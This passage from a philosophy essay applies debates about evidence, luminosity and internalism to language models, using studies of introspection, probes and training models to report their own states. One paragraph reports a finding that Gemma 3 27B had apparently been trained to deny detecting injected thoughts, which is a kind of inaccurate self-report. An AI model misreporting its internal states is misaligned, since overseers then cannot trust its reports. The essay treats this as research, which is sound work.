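A latent fact, such as the truth about Oasis, differs from an injected concept in two ways. It is a proposition, and Lindsey leaves open whether models could detect an injected proposition. It is also stored in the weights, whereas the injections changed activations. The ability to tell what one knows is a more relevant form of self-detection for case A.

Models can tell to some extent whether they know an answer. Lindsey cites Saurav Kadavath and colleagues' finding that the probabilities larger models give their answers match their accuracy reasonably well when the options are in the right format. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to predict whether it knows an answer. However, an earlier case study by Lindsey and others found that the mechanism for recognizing a familiar person or thing seems to be separate from those that retrieve information about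 it. A model might therefore act as if it can answer a question about a familiar club, even if it can't retrieve the right band.

Human memory has a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues point out that people's judgements about what they will remember can depend on shallow cues, such as familiarity, instead of on the memory itself. An internalist who required a network to inspect its stored facts directly would hold it to a standard that people may not meet.

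Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that seemed to show models detecting conflicts between stored information and the prompt. The prompts contradicted a known fact, for example by supporting Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict how strongly its internal states favoured each answer, using three categories. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the stored answer and 54% about the false one. A simple classifier that received only the initial representations of names such as "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. The model may therefore have relied on something as simple as how common the names were, rather than on any awareness of the conflict.

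An internalist who requires the model to be able to tell that it remembers a fact, not just to retrieve it, has to rely on this rough sense of what it knows. For a fact the model can't retrieve, such as who wrote the book in the probe example, these experiments provide no evidence of either ability.

### Reporting the grounds of an answer

In Anthropic's example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by parallel paths but explained its answer by describing how to carry the 1. Lindsey cites models' mistaken accounts of how they calculate as failures of the accuracy criterion. Haiku's account probably also fails the grounding criterion. Training text contains many explanations of addition that involve carrying, so the model would probably have given the same account whatever mechanism it had used. If so, even a model that did carry the 1 would be right about its method only by coincidence.

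Models do better at reporting the general considerations behind their choices. In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for imaginary people, such as which condo to buy. The researchers assigned each person random weights for five features, but the training examples showed only the resulting choices. The models' reports of how much they weighted each feature correlated with the weights that drove their choices (r = 0.54 and 0.50). Reports from models without this training were almost unrelated to those weights, so assumptions about typical buyers can't explain the result.

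This is evidence of access to stable preferences, which is different from access to how a model reached a single answer. Someone may know that she cares more about light than floor space but not know how she compared two particular flats. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have learned a fact about their preferences during training and recalled it later.

Research has mostly found that a model is no better than another model at predicting what influences its particular answers. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer. It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses or each other's. Neither model predicted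 its own responses better than the other model did. Such training can give a model true beliefs about what influences it, but the model would learn them much as a person might learn from her friends that she is easily talked out of her opinions.

These results don't rule out access to the grounds of an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable. In the addition example, there is no evidence that the model can detect which of its internal paths produced the answer.

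### Reading the model with a probe

Suppose a researcher uses a probe to find an author's name that a model has stored but never produces. Finding the name doesn't change the model's access to it. If the researcher then adds the name to the prompt, the model can read it but hasn't discovered it by reflection, much as a patient might learn from a scan that she has a swelling she can't feel. Lindsey's internality criterion supports this conclusion because it requires the causal route from the state to the report to stay inside the model.

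The researcher's note may also be wrong, since Gekhman and colleagues' probes often ranked a wrong answer first. On E=K, a model that read such a note could come to know which name the probe had ranked first, but it wouldn't usually come to know who wrote the book.

The answer is less clear if engineers connect the probe to the model permanently. If its readings appear as text, the model resembles someone wearing a heart monitor, who still learns about her heart by looking at a screen. But if the readings feed directly into later layers, the probe could become part of the network. Someone with a cochlear implant can hear through a partly artificial mechanism, and a network with a built-in probe might similarly be able to reflect on more of its states. That would be a reason to credit the modified system with access, but not the original. The model also has to be able to use the connection.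 The models that Aoki and colleagues tested received a score based on their own activations after every turn but still couldn't reliably control it.

### Training a model to report its states

Training might improve a model's reports by giving it a new ability to detect its states, or by making it report what it could already detect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in open models performing Lindsey's injection task.

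At a fairly low injection strength, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injected concepts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. They also used 400 concepts to train a fixed pattern to add to the activations. On 100 other concepts, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. The parts of the network that mattered for detection stayed much the same, so the added pattern seems mainly to have amplified an existing ability.

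The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to have created at least part of that ability. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also examined OLMo 3.1 32B, for which versions from each stage of training are public. It first distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In Gemma, one of the main features that control whether the model reports an injection was much weaker before the model was trained as an assistant.

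For an access internalist, whether training can add to a model's evidence about its own states depends on whether it creates the ability to detect them or only stops the model from denying them. A model that could already detect its states has the same evidence about them after it stops denying them, just as a shy witness has the same evidence after she starts to talk. If training creates the ability to detect a state, the state becomes accessible for the first time and can become part of the model's evidence.

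Plunkett and colleagues gave their models a second round of training on examples of accurate reports about their preferences. The models also became better at reporting preferences they already had in areas the training didn't cover. The correlation between reported and actual preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The earlier figures suggest that the models already had partial access to these preferences. It may be hard to tell whether the second round of training extended this access or taught the models to express it more accurately.

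On E=K, learning to report a state can give a model new evidence even if the state itself was already evidence. A model that knew the truth about Oasis all along might learn that it had stored this truth, and this knowledge about itself would also be part of its evidence.

Training can also change the states it is supposed to reveal. Binder and colleagues found that training a model to predict its own behaviour slightly changed that behaviour, so they tested its predictions against what the trained version did. A model trained to report its stored facts might correctly report that it had stored the truth about Oasis, but this wouldn't show what the original model could have detected when it gave the wrong name.

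## Whether evidence can depend on what the system cannot detect

Better training or design might let a network detect more of its own states, but Williamson argues that even a thinker who reflects as carefully as possible will sometimes be in a state without being able to know it. If so, access internalists may be asking for something that no ordinary thinker has. Internalists, however, argue that someone who is deceived about the world seems just as reasonable as someone who isn't, which suggests that facts a thinker can't discover by reflection make no difference to evidence.

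### A score that falls by small steps

Philosophers call a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are. Williamson argues that even feeling cold, which seems luminous, is not. He describes someone who wakes up freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She attends to how she feels all morning but can't notice any change from one millisecond to the next. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument in a form that also applies to a network.

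Suppose researchers adjust a model's activations so that its internal score for the answer "Oasis" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in 800 steps of 0.001. Let's say that the model favours the answer when the score is at least 0.5. At every step, it does all it can to find out whether it favours the answer. Now consider four claims:

1. Luminosity: if the model favours the answer at one step, it knows at that step that it does.
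2. Margin for error: if the model knows at one step that it favours the answer, it still favours the answer at the next step.
3. Beginning: the model favours the answer when the score is 0.9.
4. End: the model doesn't favour the answer when the score is 0.1.

These claims can't all be true. The model favours the answer at 0.9, so luminosity implies that it knows this. The margin for error then implies that it favours the answer at 0.899. By luminosity it knows this too, so it favours the answer at 0.898, and so on down to 0.1, where we have said it doesn't. Williamson keeps the margin for error and gives up luminosity. When the score is exactly 0.5, the model then favours the answer but can't know that it does.

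The case for the margin for error is that you don't know something if you could easily have been wrong about it. Srinivasan imagines someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen showing rain. The person doesn't know it is raining, because they would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped. Srinivasan adds that creatures like us tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. If you think a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles, you are disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. Similarly, if the model believes at 0.500 that it favours the answer, it could easily have believed this at 0.499, where the belief would have been false.

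How often luminosity fails depends on how well the model can detect its score. Suppose its sense of the score can be wrong by up to 0.02. It can then know that it favours the answer only when the score is at least 0.52. At 20 of the 401 steps where it favours the answer, it can't know that it does. Positive access fails in much the same way. The model can know that it knows only when the score is at least 0.54. Between 0.52 and 0.54, the fact that it favours the answer is part of its evidence on E=K, but it can't know that this fact is part of its evidence.

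All these failures happen near a border, but in case A the model confidently names the wrong band, and nothing suggests it is close to noticing the right one. Williamson's argument may show that thinkers can't always detect their evidence, but it gives little support to the idea that a model has evidence it is nowhere near detecting.

### Berker's replies

In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) objects that the argument assumes much of what it is supposed to prove. If the model stopped believing that it favoured the answer at exactly the step where it stopped favouring it, it would never falsely believe that it did, and its belief at 0.500 might be knowledge. Williamson could assume that the model keeps its belief from each step to the next, but this would create a sorites paradox, because the model would then still have the belief at 0.1.

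Srinivasan needs only the weaker assumption that the model could easily have kept its belief for one step too long. But many defenders of luminosity would reject even this assumption about feelings. They think that the feeling of cold and the belief that one has it are connected by their nature, so that someone who has reflected carefully believes she feels cold only if she does. Berker argues that Williamson can't simply assume there is no such connection, though he doesn't try to prove that there is one.

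Williamson also has a version of the argument that allows for this connection. In this version, a belief isn't knowledge if the thinker would have been almost as confident in a very similar case where the belief was false. Srinivasan supports this requirement with the example of Mirra, who is looking at a row of real barns with a row of fakes behind it. She is 70% confident that the first row is real, which is just enough for belief, and 69% confident that the second is. She has no false belief, yet it seems odd to say that she knows the first row is real.

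Berker thinks this requirement is too strict, because we could reasonably rely on a light that turned red when a room got too hot, even if its colour changed gradually. Srinivasan answers that the requirement isn't so demanding, because even a poor judge can meet it some of the time. We can rely on the light in a very hot room without relying on it at the exact temperature where its colour begins to change.

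It is harder to argue that a network's states are inherently connected to its beliefs about them. The network may compute a score and a report about that score by different processes, and researchers can alter one without the other. Song and colleagues found only weak agreement between models' probabilities and their replies about grammar, although the models weren't reflecting at length. Even a state that directly produced a report about itself might not give the model knowledge. Phillips (2024) argues in *Luminosity and the Phenomenal* that if experiences helped to constitute our knowledge of them, someone with this knowledge would have no grasp of what it entailed or ruled out. The same problem seems to arise when a model reports that it is thinking about love only because someone stimulated its neurons.

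Berker's other reply replaces knowledge with justified belief. A justified belief can be false, so justification doesn't require a margin for error. The model could be justified in believing that it favours the answer both at 0.500 and at 0.499. Internalists such as Smithies, whose access principle is about justification, can therefore accept Williamson's conclusion about knowledge. The drawback is that access becomes fallible, because reflection could justify a thinker in believing that something was evidence when it wasn't.

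### A system that reads its exact score

A person can't read her feelings as exact numbers, but a computer can store a score much more precisely than to the nearest 0.001. Suppose engineers add a component that outputs "yes" when the score is at least 0.5 and "no" when it is lower. If the model always believed this output, its confidence that it favoured the answer would drop from full to zero as the score fell from 0.500 to 0.499, and it could know that it favoured the answer whenever it did.

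Srinivasan accepts that the argument is about creatures like us and might not apply to a creature whose confidence jumped like this. Berker notes that ordinary physical systems rarely jump, but engineers design digital circuits to behave very much as if they jump. Whether a state is luminous for a network therefore depends partly on engineering.

A network without this component probably wouldn't escape. The outputs of its layers mostly change gradually as their inputs change, which allows training to improve them by small adjustments. If later layers process the score in the usual way, their confidence would probably fall gradually too. An internalist might also doubt that using the component counts as reflection, for the same reason that reading a heart monitor doesn't count as reflection.

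Even if the model could read its score perfectly, it would learn only that it favoured "Oasis", not whether the band really was Oasis or whether it knew the answer. If its evidence is what it knows (E=K), it would need to know that it knew the answer in order to know that the answer was part of its evidence. A network could therefore have perfect access to its scores and still be unable to tell what its evidence was.

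### Missing evidence

Williamson describes a man at a zoo who sees a mule cleverly painted to look like a zebra. The man believes that he has seen a zebra and that this is part of his evidence. It isn't part of his evidence, because it is false, but he is in no position to know that. Negative access therefore fails, as it does for the person looking at a white wall under red light. A model that reads a convincing forgery in its context window is in a similar position. Reading its own scores exactly wouldn't help, because its mistake is about the document.

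Negative access can also fail without any mistake. Williamson imagines an animal that gains knowledge through several senses at once, almost none of it about what its evidence leaves out. To find out that a proposition is missing from its evidence, the animal would have to search everything it knows, which takes time. It might wait for a signal that it had found the proposition and give up after five minutes. Until then, for all it knows, the signal could still come, so it doesn't know that the proposition is missing, even if it is.

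A program can search every word in a model's context window, though this might not reveal everything the text implies. It can't search the weights this way. The model can only try to recall a fact and, if it fails, conclude that the fact isn't stored. That conclusion would usually be wrong for the facts Calderon and colleagues tested. Even with thinking, GPT-5 failed the test for knowledge on about 16% of the facts, but it had encoded three-quarters of those. Whether the model would also be wrong about its evidence depends on whether it knows the facts it has stored but can't recall.

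### Accurate text and forged text

If two situations give a thinker the same evidence whenever the thinker can't tell them apart, small differences cause a problem. Williamson describes a series of rods in which each rod looks the same length as the next, but the first and last are easy to tell apart. Similarly, a model might be unable to distinguish any score from the next one down but easily distinguish 0.9 from 0.1. If its evidence were the same for each pair of neighbouring scores, it would also be the same at 0.9 and 0.1. Internalists can avoid this problem by comparing exact internal duplicates.

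In two possible worlds, developers train a model in exactly the same way on the same text, so the two models have identical weights. In the first world the text is accurate. In the second, forgers made up much of it, including every report that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, but enough of the text is genuine for "Oasis" to refer to a real band in both worlds. When asked where Oasis played its first gig, both models output "the Boardwalk", but only the first model's answer is correct.

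This is a version of the new evil demon problem, in which a demon deceives someone who is internally just like us. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen originally used the problem against reliabilism. We can turn it into an argument against E=K:

1. The two models are equally justified in their answers.
2. How justified an answer is depends only on how well the model's evidence supports it.
3. So each model's evidence supports its answer equally well.
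4. On E=K, the second model's evidence gives its answer much less support than the first model's does.
5. So E=K is false.

The first step is plausible because both models learned from the same text in the same way, and neither could discover the forgery by reflection. Many externalists reject it and call the deceived thinker only reasonable, responsible or excusable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Cohen's answer that "reasonable" and "rational" are virtually synonyms for "justified", and that epistemologists have been interested in this status whatever we call it.

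Someone could also accept the first step and reject the second. Alvin Goldman once suggested that a belief is justified if the process behind it would be reliable in normal worlds, meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about how ours works. Learning from text might pass this test even if forgers had corrupted the text in one world. The second model's answer would then be justified by the reliability of that process in normal worlds rather than by the model's evidence.

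The fourth step assumes that networks can know things. If they can, the claim about the Boardwalk is part of the first model's evidence but can't be part of the second's, because it is false in the second model's world.

Internalists usually go further and say that the two models have the same evidence. This doesn't follow from the argument, because different evidence can support an answer equally well. Access internalists think the evidence is the same because reflection can't reach anything in one model that it can't reach in the other. Mentalists can agree as long as they don't count knowing as a mental state. Williamson does count it as one, so on his view the models differ mentally despite having identical weights.

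### Duplicates that actually exist

Philosophers have to imagine internal duplicates of people, but companies routinely run many copies of the same model. Two copies can carry out exactly the same computation, given the same input, software and random choices.

Copies of one model share a training history, so they can't differ in whether their training text was accurate when people wrote it, but they can differ in their surroundings. Suppose two copies in different buildings each receive the message that the room they monitor is at 21 degrees, and the message is true for only one of them. On E=K, only that copy can have the temperature as part of its evidence.

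The same model at two different times can also provide a pair of duplicates. It might correctly name a town's mayor in March and give the same name in June, after an election it has no information about has replaced that mayor. If the prompts are identical and don't mention the date, nothing inside the model need have changed, but on E=K it has lost a piece of evidence. People lose knowledge in the same way when a mayor is replaced and they haven't heard about it.

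These examples mainly help by making the problem less remote, so an externalist can't dismiss it on the grounds that our intuitions about demons are unreliable. Making copies can't settle whether internal duplicates are equally justified or whether evidence alone determines this, because both sides already accept that duplicates can differ in whether they are right. We also couldn't test the copies for a difference in evidence, because they would respond identically to the same inputs.

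Ordinary duplicates can also count against internalism. In *Access Externalism*, Gibbons (2006) describes making an omelette and reasonably expecting to find cream cheese for it in the refrigerator. He fails to notice a note on the refrigerator door saying there is none left. Gibbons thinks he should have known better, so his belief that he will have a cream cheese omelette isn't justified. In an otherwise similar world with cream cheese and no note, the same belief is justified, even though he is internally the same.

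Suppose, similarly, that two copies of a model are writing software, and only one has a file in its project folder warning that a function is broken. Neither opens the folder, and both use the function. If Gibbons is right, only the copy with the warning should have known not to use it. An internalist can reply that both copies were equally careless, and the one without the warning was lucky. Gibbons answers that we could almost always have missed something, so very few beliefs would be justified if that possibility were enough to make them unjustified. The warning also differs from the forgery because the copy could have found it by opening a file, whereas the model trained on forged text might have had no way to discover the deception.

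### Evidential support and good dispositions

The model trained on forged text seems to have some evidence for its answer, and a defender of E=K might look for a truth the model knows that could provide it. Williamson once suggested that people who suffer an illusion know how things appear to them. Kelly objects that people rarely form beliefs about appearances, as the example of the bloodied knife illustrates. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (Kelly 2025) develops this objection by comparing two victims of a demon. Their beliefs about the world respond equally well to how things appear, but only one has beliefs about the appearances themselves. On E=K, only that victim seems to have evidence. Kelly thinks these extra beliefs shouldn't make such a large difference.

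The objection is stronger for what a model has learned from forged text. The demon's victims could at least notice how things look to them if asked, but a model usually can't recall the reports it learned from.

Kelly thinks a defender of E=K may do best to deny that knowledge requires belief. The first victim would then know how things appeared without having a belief about it. This would also remove the main obstacle to saying that models know latent facts. But Kelly makes the suggestion for people whose beliefs are sensitive to the appearances. In case A, the model's wrong answer doesn't seem sensitive to the truth it has stored, so the suggestion wouldn't automatically apply.

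Williamson replies that the deceived thinker lacks evidence but relied on a good disposition. On this view, we might call a belief reasonable because the thinker's evidence supports it or because she showed good cognitive dispositions in forming it. In unlucky circumstances, good dispositions can lead to beliefs with no support. Bad dispositions can also lead to supported beliefs, and when they happen to produce knowledge, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio calls it "unreasonable knowledge".

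This gives defenders of E=K a good explanation of why the two models seem equally reasonable. Their weights are identical, so they respond to questions in the same way. But for the explanation to work, whether a disposition is good can't depend only on how well it works in the model's own world, because trusting text has worked much worse for the second model. Williamson can say that the second model was in unfavourable circumstances, but it has never been in any others.

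Kelly rejects Williamson's explanation. A murderer who plants a butler's fingerprints on the weapon relies on investigators to respond rationally to the evidence. If they conclude that the butler is guilty, their belief is rational on that occasion, not just the product of a good general disposition. Kelly thinks the demon does the same on a larger scale, and one could say this about the forgers too. But the investigators know some relevant truths, such as where the fingerprints were, and these can be evidence on E=K. It is less clear that the demon's victims know anything comparable, and Kelly's own objection calls this into question.

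Kelly concludes that evidence includes what we know and other things, such as experiences. Someone's belief that she has a headache is justified by the headache itself, not by a proposition about it. On this view, people in normal circumstances have more evidence than the demon's victims, and so can know more, but the victims have enough to be rational. This would be an attractive verdict on the two models if something in a network could play the role of an experience. The most obvious candidate is a strong tendency to give a particular answer. But if that tendency counted as evidence, the model in case A would have evidence for the wrong band.

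### Answering against a latent fact

On E=K, whether the model in case A has evidence against its own answer depends on whether it knows the truth about Oasis. We can assess its dispositions without settling whether it knows. It answered a reverse question immediately and confidently, and whether this shows a good disposition depends partly on how we describe what it did. GPT-5 can directly recall most of the facts in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, so answering factual questions immediately may seem like a fairly good policy. Answering reverse questions immediately is a worse policy, especially since thinking often corrects mistakes on them. A model that can think first but confidently gives a name without thinking shows a poor disposition. If it has to answer at once, it would do better to express doubt, but that requires some sense of whether it is remembering or guessing.

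The model trained on forged text may have good dispositions but lack evidence, whereas the model in case A may have evidence but poor dispositions.

Another of Gibbons's examples is closer to case A. He checks the refrigerator in the evening and finds no cream cheese, but by morning he has forgotten, and out of habit he expects to have some in his omelette. Gibbons thinks he should have known better because he ought to have remembered. But we don't expect people to remember everything they have read, and a model's training text is more like a lifetime of reading than a look in the refrigerator the night before. It would be fairer to say that the model should have remembered if it had correctly named the club earlier in the same conversation.

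Assessing dispositions doesn't make rationality easier to detect by reflection. A model may be unable to tell that it does worse on reverse questions, just as it may be unable to tell that it has stored the answer to one. Berker observes that rationality seems to involve doing the best one can with what one has, so it is hard to accept that rationality depends on undetectable facts. On that view, we couldn't blame a model that had no reason to expect trouble. But if the model had learned that models often fail on reverse questions, and could recall this by thinking, it would have an accessible reason to think before naming a band.
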